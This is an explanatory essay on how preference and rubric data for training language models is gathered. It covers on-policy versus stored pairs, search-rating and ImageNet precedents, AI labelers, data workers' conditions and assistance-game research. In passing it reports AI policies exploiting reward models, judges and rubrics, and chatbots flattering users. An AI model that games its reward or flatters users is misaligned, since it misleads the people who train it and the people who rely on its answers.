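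Fresh pairs do not always give better results, though. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same automatic preference model to label both stored and fresh pairs, so that only the responses differed. The stored responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models. The table gives the length-adjusted share of questions on which each policy's answer beat a reference answer.

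| Model | Before | Stored pairs | Fresh pairs | Stored, then stored again | Stored, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama-3, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, gained three times as much from fresh pairs as from stored ones. It did best, at 44.5%, after two rounds of fresh pairs and no stored ones. Zephyr started much weaker and gained more than twice as much from stored pairs as from fresh ones. After that first round, it also gained little more from stored pairs, while fresh pairs added 12.5 points. Phi-2's results changed so little that the changes could be noise.

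Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, the model has learned little about what people prefer and needs a wider range of responses than it can generate itself. In the second, it has learned the basics and benefits more from high-quality pairs, and its own outputs become the better source. The boundary between the stages depends on the model, so a stored dataset that is valuable to one lab can be nearly useless to another.

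Even a model's own outputs go out of date within a single training run. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of its own responses, and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated them. A reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt. On the same kind of test that Sun and colleagues used, training on pairs generated entirely by the starting model raised the score from 27.3% to 53.2%. Updating that copy every 10 training steps brought the score to 81.6%, and updating it at every step brought it to 83.1%. On mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step.

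Periodic updates therefore did about as well as constant ones and clearly better than none, but the batches between updates were tiny by the standards of human labeling. In the chat experiment, 32 steps were a full pass through the prompts, and the researchers found training too unstable when they updated only every 100 steps. A computer labeled every pair immediately, whereas people who deliver labels once a week leave a much longer gap between the outputs they judge and the policy that learns from them. Nobody has run this experiment with human labelers.

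Pairs written by an unrelated model can be even less useful. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by a smaller model, aya-3B, and often gained nothing. With pairs written by EuroLLM-9B itself, DPO came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality, although the smaller model's responses may also have been worse.

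Stored comparisons are therefore most useful early, for a model that can't yet write answers as good as the ones in the dataset, and for training a reward model that will judge newer outputs. They are least useful for directly training a model that already writes better than the models whose answers the labelers compared. *Tulu 3* suggests this is why its own data beat UltraFeedback by 3.3 points for a 70-billion-parameter model but by only 1.8 for one with 8 billion. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the current model writes a batch of pairs before training starts or resumes, and the lab mixes them with existing datasets.

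## Search rating and image labeling: why companies could staff this work

Companies were already paying many people to make judgments for computer systems before anyone trained language models on preferences. Google had evaluators comparing pages of search results by 2008, and from 2009 researchers could train image models on millions of photographs that people had checked through Amazon Mechanical Turk. A lab that wanted comparison labels could model the work on these jobs and often hire through an existing vendor. This may have helped RLHF spread, although no lab has named it as a reason for adopting the method.

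### Comparing pages of search results

Huffman (2008), who ran search evaluation at Google, imagines in *Search evaluation at Google* an engineer who wants to move every page whose title starts with the letter T up three places in the results, and who has a few example searches for which this works well. Huffman's team of statisticians and software engineers tested such ideas on a representative sample of searches, where he expected this one to do badly.

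Google's team wrote an experiment plan for each proposed change. Trained evaluators in many countries saw two sets of results side by side, or rated one result at a time. Google also showed the new results to a small fraction of its users and recorded what they clicked. It launched more than 450 improvements in 2007, each after an evaluation.

The choice of searches could change a test's result. Google once tested an update that treated more words as synonyms, and it looked good on an unweighted sample of the searches it affected. The team then gave more weight to searches where the change would matter most to users, and found that the update treated far too many words as synonyms, including "small" and "big" in Chinese.

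Google's search rating program had about 16,000 raters by 2023, according to its public overview, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). Outside vendors employed the raters, who had to pass a test on the guidelines. In a side-by-side experiment, a rater sees the results for a search with and without a proposed change, then tells Google which set is better and why. Each experiment typically samples a few hundred searches. Google ran 124,942 of these experiments in 2023, or about 340 a day, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*.

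The full guidelines are public and more than 170 pages long. Google revises them when raters find a concept especially hard. In 2020, for example, it added advice on when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry is a useful result. The Google (2024) edition has sections on acquiring and releasing tasks, and it ends with a log of changes, which would help anyone who reuses old labels.

Search raters have to guess what a stranger wanted, as InstructGPT's labelers did. Someone who searches for "mercury" may mean the planet or the chemical element. Someone in California who searches for "batman" almost certainly doesn't mean the city in Turkey, so a page about the city gets the lowest rating. Google tells raters to set aside their own opinions and represent the people of their region.

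Google mainly uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work. No single rating changes a page's position, and people could never rate trillions of pages. But Google also uses ratings as positive and negative examples to improve its systems, which is closer to what a lab does with comparison labels. Labs face the same shortage of human judgments and use reward models to deal with it.

### Repeated votes on photographs

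ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that became the standard training set for image recognition. Deng, Dong and colleagues introduced it in *ImageNet* (2009). They took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and used image search engines to find candidate photographs for each category. Only about 10% of the search results were correct, so people had to check them.

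A worker on Mechanical Turk saw the definition of a category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and marked the ones that showed the right object. Several people judged each image. If each person is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time.

Some categories needed more votes than others, because people agree more easily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. For each category, the researchers first collected at least 10 votes on each image in a sample. They used these to estimate how confident they could be in a given pattern of votes, then collected votes on the remaining images until each reached a set level of confidence. When they checked 80 categories, the labels were 99.7% correct on average.

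The first version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The label on a photograph of a Burmese cat stays correct as models improve, so research groups could train on the same labels for years without hiring a labeler or knowing who had done the work.

Commercial labeling was often just as simple. In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at the data company Mercor, recalls that Mechanical Turk jobs included sorting spam and marking stop signs in images for self-driving cars. Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang wrote the article in Chinese for the WeChat account 硅星人Pro, and Huxiu later republished it.

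### The counterparts in preference labeling

Most parts of a preference-labeling project have a close counterpart in one or both of these older kinds of work.

| Part of the work | Search rating | ImageNet | Preference labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unit | Two sets of results for one search, or a single result | One photograph and one category | Two or more outputs for one prompt |
| Guidelines | More than 170 pages | A definition and a link | From one sentence to a detailed document |
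| Checks on workers | A test on the guidelines | Repeated votes | Screening tests, gold questions, agreement rates |
| Source of workers | Outside vendors | Mechanical Turk | Vendors, Upwork, Mechanical Turk |
| Stored data | Ratings | A fixed public dataset | Comparison labels, sometimes public |
| Users of the data | Search engineers and analysts | Any research group | Researchers training reward models and policies |

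Preference labeling most closely resembles search rating. In both, people compare alternatives for a stranger's request, and a separate technical team uses their judgments. The idea of a dataset that remains in use after its original project ends came from image labeling.

Unlike image labeling, preference labeling had no agreed right answer. Repeated votes make an image label nearly certain, but in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, taking the majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers only a little. Search raters already worked without a definite answer. Huffman writes that comparing search engines is "never black and white", because nearly every change improves some searches and harms others.

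The items to be labeled also changed with the model. ImageNet's photographs stayed the same, but each new policy a lab trains produces new outputs to judge. This was partly familiar from search, where raters always compared the current version with a proposed one. Training a policy on the predicted judgments was new. If search raters wrongly favor a change, Google may launch one bad update, but training can amplify a bad habit that labelers share, as happened with copied sentences in 2019.

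### Whether the fit helped the method spread

The best documented link between the two fields is mathematical. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach to reward modeling came from earlier work on "learning to rank", which trains a program to order lists such as search results. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), Burges, Shaked and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of search results. They converted the difference between two results' scores into a probability with the same formula that reward models use. Other researchers took their pairs from clicks. If a user skips the first two results and clicks the third, a program can record that the user preferred the third to each of the others.

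This explains where the formula came from, but it doesn't show that anyone chose RLHF because search companies knew how to hire raters. Researchers can use a published formula without access to a search company's raters.

Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, written by someone who was still employed as a rater, names Lionbridge among the companies that supplied Google's raters. OpenAI found some of its 2020 summarization labelers through the same company. Labs plausibly saved time by using firms that already knew how to recruit, test and pay people. But OpenAI also used Upwork, a general freelancing site, so it didn't depend on a specialist in search rating.

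The InstructGPT footnote saying that companies commonly tune models on human data is weaker evidence. Managers would have recognized the expense, and many had probably approved something similar. But "human data" covers almost any kind of label, and the footnote doesn't mention vendors, batches or why OpenAI chose its own method.

A simpler explanation is that labs adopted RLHF because it worked. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred even a small InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3. InstructGPT models also made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt. These results gave companies a good reason to copy the method even if the labeling was awkward to organize.

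In the same paper, OpenAI also tested training data that a lab could use without hiring anybody. It trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of existing public language tasks with instructions added. Against OpenAI's own supervised model, the version trained on FLAN won about 30% of comparisons and the version trained on T0 won about 27%, while InstructGPT won 73%. InstructGPT had an advantage because OpenAI's labelers judged the models on the kinds of requests it had trained on.

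Both explanations can be true, and InstructGPT's success is not enough to distinguish them, because ease of staffing matters only if a method works. The most direct evidence would be budgets, internal memos or interviews with the people who made the decisions. Without these, one could compare labs that expected the same benefit but had different amounts of experience with labelers. If ease of staffing mattered, the more experienced labs should have started earlier. One could also check which method labs chose when two had similar results but different staffing needs.

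The public record allows only rough versions of these tests. Google had thousands of raters under contract when OpenAI, which didn't run a search engine, released ChatGPT, so having raters was not enough to put a company first. But Google had other reasons to be cautious about releasing a chatbot, and vendors could supply labelers to any lab that paid them, so the comparison provides little evidence for or against the weaker claim that the existence of vendors helped every lab.

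Ziegler and colleagues gave up online labeling even though it had produced better summaries, citing software complexity and quality control among their reasons. Convenience is therefore a documented reason for collecting labels in batches, but only a possible reason for using human preferences at all.

### Models take over many comparisons

Labs have since handed much of the comparing to models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. They gave the model a conversation, two possible responses and one principle from a short written list, and used the probability it assigned to each response as the label. They then combined about 183,000 of these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

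In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether AI labels could replace human ones, using OpenAI's Reddit summarization task. Human judges preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those from a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. When judges compared the two policies with each other, neither had a clear advantage. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

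Labs switched from human labelers to a model where the model was cheaper and did about as well. This suggests that results and cost drove their choices. If they had used human comparisons mainly because they knew how to staff them, they would probably have kept the labelers longer.

The rest of the workflow changed much less. An AI judge still compares two outputs, and written principles serve as its labeling guidelines. The lab can store the judge's answers and use them to train a reward model or run DPO, as before. These parts carried over because training only requires a record of which output won.

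When a model does the labeling, the reason for large batches mostly disappears. A model can judge the current policy's outputs within seconds and at any hour, so training doesn't have to wait for a contractor. Lanchantin and colleagues could collect fresh judgments at every training step because a reward model did the judging. Researchers returned to fresh labels once a program could do the labeling, which supports the idea that batches were an adaptation to human working hours.

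People still compare and rate outputs, especially where a lab wants to check the models' judgment. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the answers for faults such as flattering the user. Other contractors review that kind of work, and a single project can have more than 10,000 people.

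Google's search raters now also judge text that a language model wrote. The September 2025 edition of Google's rater guidelines added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

### Professionals write the criteria

The largest new demand is for rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an article that The Verge published with New York Magazine in March, reports that training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded intelligent but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Labs hoped professionals could write rubrics that tested answers with similar precision in finance, law and other fields.

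On one Mercor project, workers invented a request, wrote the ideal answer and then listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Sometimes a lab wanted only "stumpers", the workers' term for requests that its model couldn't yet handle.

Huxiu gives the example of a manager who tells an AI assistant, "I want to go to Shanghai next week to meet someone, please arrange it." The vendor builds a simulated office with email, a calendar and a booking system. An expert might then write a rubric with four criteria and assign points to each.

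| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right person in earlier messages | 4 | Yes |
| Avoids conflicts in the calendar | 3 | No |
| Books suitable travel | 2 | Yes |
| Emails the details to the right address | 1 | Yes |

A grader, which can be a person or a model, checks each criterion, and the score is

rubric score = points for criteria met / total points

or 7/10 = 0.7 here. The lab can use this number as the reward. Real rubrics are longer. The Chinese data company UniPat has published 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases with about 22 criteria each, and some tasks elsewhere have more than 100.

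A rubric stays useful longer than a comparison label because it describes what any good answer to a request must do, rather than which of two particular texts is better. A lab can apply it to text that a policy writes a year later, so the expert can finish long before training starts. A policy can still exploit its reward, because an answer can meet every criterion and be poor in a way the expert didn't anticipate.

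A rubric also loses its value once models pass it reliably. Dzieza describes a linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week. Late in 2025 he could barely manage one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended.

The change to rubrics leaves several parts of the older workflow in place. Workers still follow written instructions, reviewers still check their work, and vendors still deliver stored data in batches. Vendors supply some datasets to only one lab and sell others to several customers to spread the cost. The task unit has changed, and so has the role of the agreed answer. In 2019, Scale used agreed answers to check its labelers. Now the lab buys a "golden output", the ideal answer to a task, as part of the data.

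Engineering and data work are less separate than they used to be. One person told Huang and Wang that about 90% of researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek work on data. They also describe research teams labeling data themselves while they wait for computing time. The teams can do this only because the labels can be ready before the training run.

Rubrics mostly support the rival to the staffing argument, which is that the labs decided what they needed and the workforce followed. Few vendors had lawyers or chemists ready to write rubrics. Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and turned to training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Mahapatra told Huang and Wang that he had seen the demand coming but had not expected the supply of experts to catch up so quickly. Yet vendors could adapt partly because they already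 had contracts, software and review procedures for selling human judgment in batches.

### Who waits between batches

Working in batches lets a lab stop after each delivery and see whether the data helped. Dzieza gives the example of a lab that finds its model weak in chemistry. The lab pays a vendor, which hires chemists to work until there is enough data for a batch. The project then pauses while the lab trains and tests its model. Afterward, the lab may ask for a slightly different kind of task, only organic chemists, or biology instead. It may also have enough data, or choose another vendor.

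If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or sets tighter time limits. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that labs keep vendors uninformed and vendors do the same to workers. Some labs don't know yet what they will need, and others are comparing prices.

Contractors in OpenAI's 2017 experiments sometimes waited a minute for new clips, while workers on batched projects can wait weeks. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of them under pseudonyms. One of them, Katya, joined a Mercor project that paused two days later and was canceled within the week. On her next project, managers announced tasks half an hour in advance, and everyone rushed to finish as many as possible before the tasks ran out.

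About 5,000 people worked on a Mercor project for Meta that involved tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November, Mercor ended the project because of "scope changes" and invited them to a new one that paid $16 an hour for the same work. Katya was invited but declined.

Screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an excerpt on Longreads. In *I Work in Hollywood*, she describes a project that was supposed to last two months but ended without notice after two weeks.

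Mercor replied to Fowler that it tries to give people as much notice as possible when projects change. Its spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that the work is project-based contract work that can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Mercor and the workers agree about how the projects run but dispute whether the terms are fair and the contracts are legal. In three class actions filed against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article, the plaintiffs argue that it controls the work so closely that its contractors should count as employees.

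Interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and workers with a grievance may be more willing to talk. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint study by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. The medians were 29 paid hours a week and $15 an hour. At those medians, three unpaid hours of waiting lower the effective wage to about $13.60, and eight lower it to about $11.80.

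The respondents did many kinds of data work, and a union's survey may attract people who are unhappy with their jobs. But waiting is to be expected when vendors keep more people available than they need. Independent contractors cost a vendor almost nothing between tasks, and having extra contractors available gets the next batch done quickly.

Labs can use batches without this arrangement. OpenAI used them in 2020, but it paid its summarization labelers by the hour and kept the good ones for the whole project. A lab or vendor could also pay people a retainer during pauses and count it as part of the cost of the data. Vendors take on some risk too. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that the labeling company Sama is closing and selling its assets, though Sama blames lawsuits rather than gaps between orders.

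The pressure can also damage the labels. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a time limit thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker told Dzieza that her limit had dropped from eight hours to three and a half, and she then asked chatbots to help her write stumpers. Vendors forbid this because a lab that pays for human expertise doesn't want to train on another model's text. Mercor told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms used AI on a task.

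Reviewers on OpenAI projects watch for repeated words, unusual punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions describe AI detection software as unreliable and forbid its use. They also forbid reviewers to tell workers what made them suspicious. Like disguising gold questions, this secrecy makes the checks harder to evade. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Secrecy helps less against this behavior because the resulting labels look like anyone else's unless a second person judges the same outputs.

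## Assistance games: what learning by live interaction asks of people

In the projects described so far, people judged what a model had already produced. In an assistance game, a person and a machine work on a task together, and the machine has to infer the person's goal from what the person does. Supporters present this as an alternative to RLHF. It seems to demand much more of people, because they can't pause partway through a shared task and return to it next week, as they could with a batch of stored comparisons.

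### One reward, and a goal only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), contains the standard definition. A human and a robot share an environment. At each step both see its current state, both choose an action, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. The value of a pair of policies is

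J(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the two actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The robot can score well only if the human does, so it gains by learning about θ, and the human gains by revealing it.

In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

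If the robot had to act immediately, its best choice would be to make 50 of each, worth 50 points whatever θ is. Suppose instead that it waits a turn while the human makes two of whichever item is worth more. If the human makes two staples, the robot learns that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 points on average, 17.5 more than if it had acted immediately.

The human can do slightly better by teaching. If θ is 0.49, making two staples earns the human 1.02 points, while making one of each earns 1.00. But the robot responds to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 points, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 points by making one of each and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to show that a person who performs a task perfectly is not always the best teacher of it. Averaged over all values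 of θ, teaching adds only about 0.3 points in this example, so nearly all the benefit comes from waiting.

The best pair of policies depends on both players having agreed on a strategy beforehand, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can program people to follow one. Computing the strategy is also hard. The paper shows that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single player, but the number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible goals.

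### Asking when the answer matters

Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained the case for assistance in an interview on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast. In reward learning, he said, one module estimates what people want and a separate module acts on the estimate. An assistant does both at once, so its plans can include things it expects to learn later.

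His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. Suppose the right pie is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth 1, and all three are equally likely. Guessing earns 4 points on average, so asking is worthwhile as long as interrupting Alice takes less than 6 points off the score.

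By the same reasoning, an assistant can put off questions until the answers would affect what it does. A household robot designed only to learn all of someone's preferences might ask where they would hide if Martians invaded. The answer is relevant to the reward, but an assistant can wait to ask until an invasion looks likely. An assistant can also learn without asking. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl in the same session, whereas a reward learner would watch the whole session and help in the next.

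People often suggested a compromise that alternates between a few steps of reward learning and a few steps of acting, so Shah and his co-authors considered it too. They argue that it doesn't work, because the two modules still don't share information when planning. Batched labeling has a similar limit, because its rounds give the policy no incentive to ask a user anything.

These arguments concern an ideal assistant that reasons perfectly, and Shah says the paper set aside the question of how to build one. He also distinguishes what a trained system does from how a lab trains it. A lab could use human feedback, including comparisons, to train a model that behaves like an assistant. If labelers consistently preferred a well-timed question to a guess, training on the stored labels would reward asking.

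### What a lab would have to supply

| Need | Comparison labeling | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| People | Contractors who judge finished outputs | People who act alongside the system, or a realistic model of them |
| Setting | Prompts and a labeling page | An environment in which both players can act |
| Goals | Guidelines on what counts as better | A range of possible goals and a way to score progress toward each |
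| Policy | One that scores well with the reward model | One that infers the goal while it acts |

Shah says the main difficulty in training agents to work with people is that nobody can put a person into the training loop for a million episodes. People also differ, and they change their behavior as they get better at a task, so a policy that works with one person may not work with another.

A comparison avoids these demands because any trained contractor can make it later. It also makes sense without a record of what the contractor did before or afterward. An action in a shared task is harder to interpret. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns building one of two Tetris shapes, and what the robot infers from each move depends on the human's entire policy. If the shapes differ in a single square, a person who always places that square first reveals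 the goal in one move, while a person who builds from left to right may reveal nothing until the end.

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020) objects to collecting information before training, because people know least then about what would help the machine. The objection applies fully to labeling done in a single batch but less to labeling done in several, since a lab can change its requests between rounds.

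### A building assistant in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough attempt to supply everything in the table. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The player can see a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each one incorrectly placed or removed. The game has about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20.

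The researchers needed a model of how people build. They recorded five people over 18 sessions, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping, and tested eight models. Two models trained only to earn points predicted people's actions badly and built too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Three models trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and even the best had finished only 71% of a house after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people.

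The other three models combined imitation with planning. They started from what a person would probably do next and searched ahead for actions that would help build the house. The one the researchers chose completed 26% of the house in three minutes and 91% in 20, close to the human figures. It plans as if its partner will do nothing, so it doesn't deliberately teach as the human does in the office supplies example.

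PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF, failed to train a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about blocks were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting from acting. Their method extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and the search uses both predictions to try out sequences of actions.

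If the network predicts an 80% chance that a position should hold a stone block and a 20% chance that it should stay empty, placing the stone earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the chance of stone is only 40%, placing it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the player's next moves make the goal clearer.

The table shows results with the chosen human model on houses the assistants had not seen in training. Actions are the blocks the human model placed or broke.

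| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the human's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate the expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved about 27% of the human model's actions. The gain in completion is about as large as its margin of error.

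Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

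This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real ones, at least in a small game with a precise goal. The evidence that assistance games beat RLHF is much weaker, because the study has no RLHF baseline. The researchers explain the omission by saying that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and nobody could say whether stepping left was better than stepping up. They might have asked people to compare longer clips, as in the 2017 robot experiments, though the second player would have complicated the training. The imitation-trained assistant also had only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero trained on millions of steps with the true score.

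### Later work and slow adoption

Laidlaw and colleagues propose the same approach for chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the chat had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so that the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user had missed. The judge would have the task description, which should make it harder to fool than a labeler who must guess what a stranger wanted. But a policy could still learn to exploit mistakes by the judge or the simulated user, much as RLHF policies exploit a reward model.

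*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that can talk to a user as well as act. In its tests, the agent's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user. This is more realistic, since no lab will have a perfect model of its customers. A simulated user may still be easier to help than a real one, though.

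*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game repeated many times, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. Over time, the pair's results approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The average shortfall from that 63% shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The guarantee also depends on the human following one of the paper's algorithms, which is a lot to ask of a contractor and even more to ask of a customer.

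Assistance games have had little influence on how labs train models. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* is a retrospective by a researcher who began working on them as an intern at Berkeley in 2017 and who thinks they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory. The internship project tried to relax the assumption that people know what they want. Someone who has never eaten durian can't say whether they like it, so the robot has to track both the person's tastes and what the person believes about them, which makes planning even harder. These reasons are technical, so they don't directly support the idea that RLHF won because companies could staff it more easily.

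### How much of the contrast remains

AssistanceZero did not need people during training. The researchers recorded all 18 sessions beforehand, then used the human model in place of people, as RLHF uses a reward model. This is much like collecting labels in a single batch, and it carries a similar risk. The recorded players had built alone or with a skilled human, and people may behave differently with an AI assistant that makes odd mistakes. A lab could record new sessions with each new assistant and retrain the human model, which would mean collecting data in successive batches.

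Under the published settings, AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds, with 256 copies of the game each running 64 steps per round, or about 8.2 million steps in total. If real players had replaced the human model, they would have needed about 2,300 hours at one action per second. That amount of labor is not unreasonable, since OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons also took thousands of hours. But 256 people would have to play at once for nine hours, with the software waiting for the slowest of them at every step, and they would need another nine hours whenever the researchers changed a setting and started again. The delays would be far worse than those that made live labeling awkward in 2019.

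Comparison labeling can also be described as an assistance game. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that their method could be seen as an instance of Hadfield-Menell's framework in which the human can interact only by stating preferences. Similarly, Shah finds that assistance is equivalent to reward learning if all the communication happens in a first phase and the machine then acts without further contact.

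So the two approaches differ mainly in what people's work records, and less in when people do it. Comparison labels can supply a reward. A recording of someone building a house shows how people act when they already have a goal, but a lab still needs another way to score the result. In Minecraft, the blueprint made exact scoring possible. A request such as the beach summary has no blueprint, so a lab training an assistant by this method would need a judge of good summaries, which it might well train on stored comparisons.

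The two methods also differ after training. A model trained on comparisons learns what labelers tended to prefer, and it may or may not have learned to check whether the current user agrees. An assistant trained in assistance games starts each session unsure of the goal and changes its plan as the user acts. The user therefore does part of the teaching, unpaid and without guidelines, by breaking a misplaced block or answering a question about pie.
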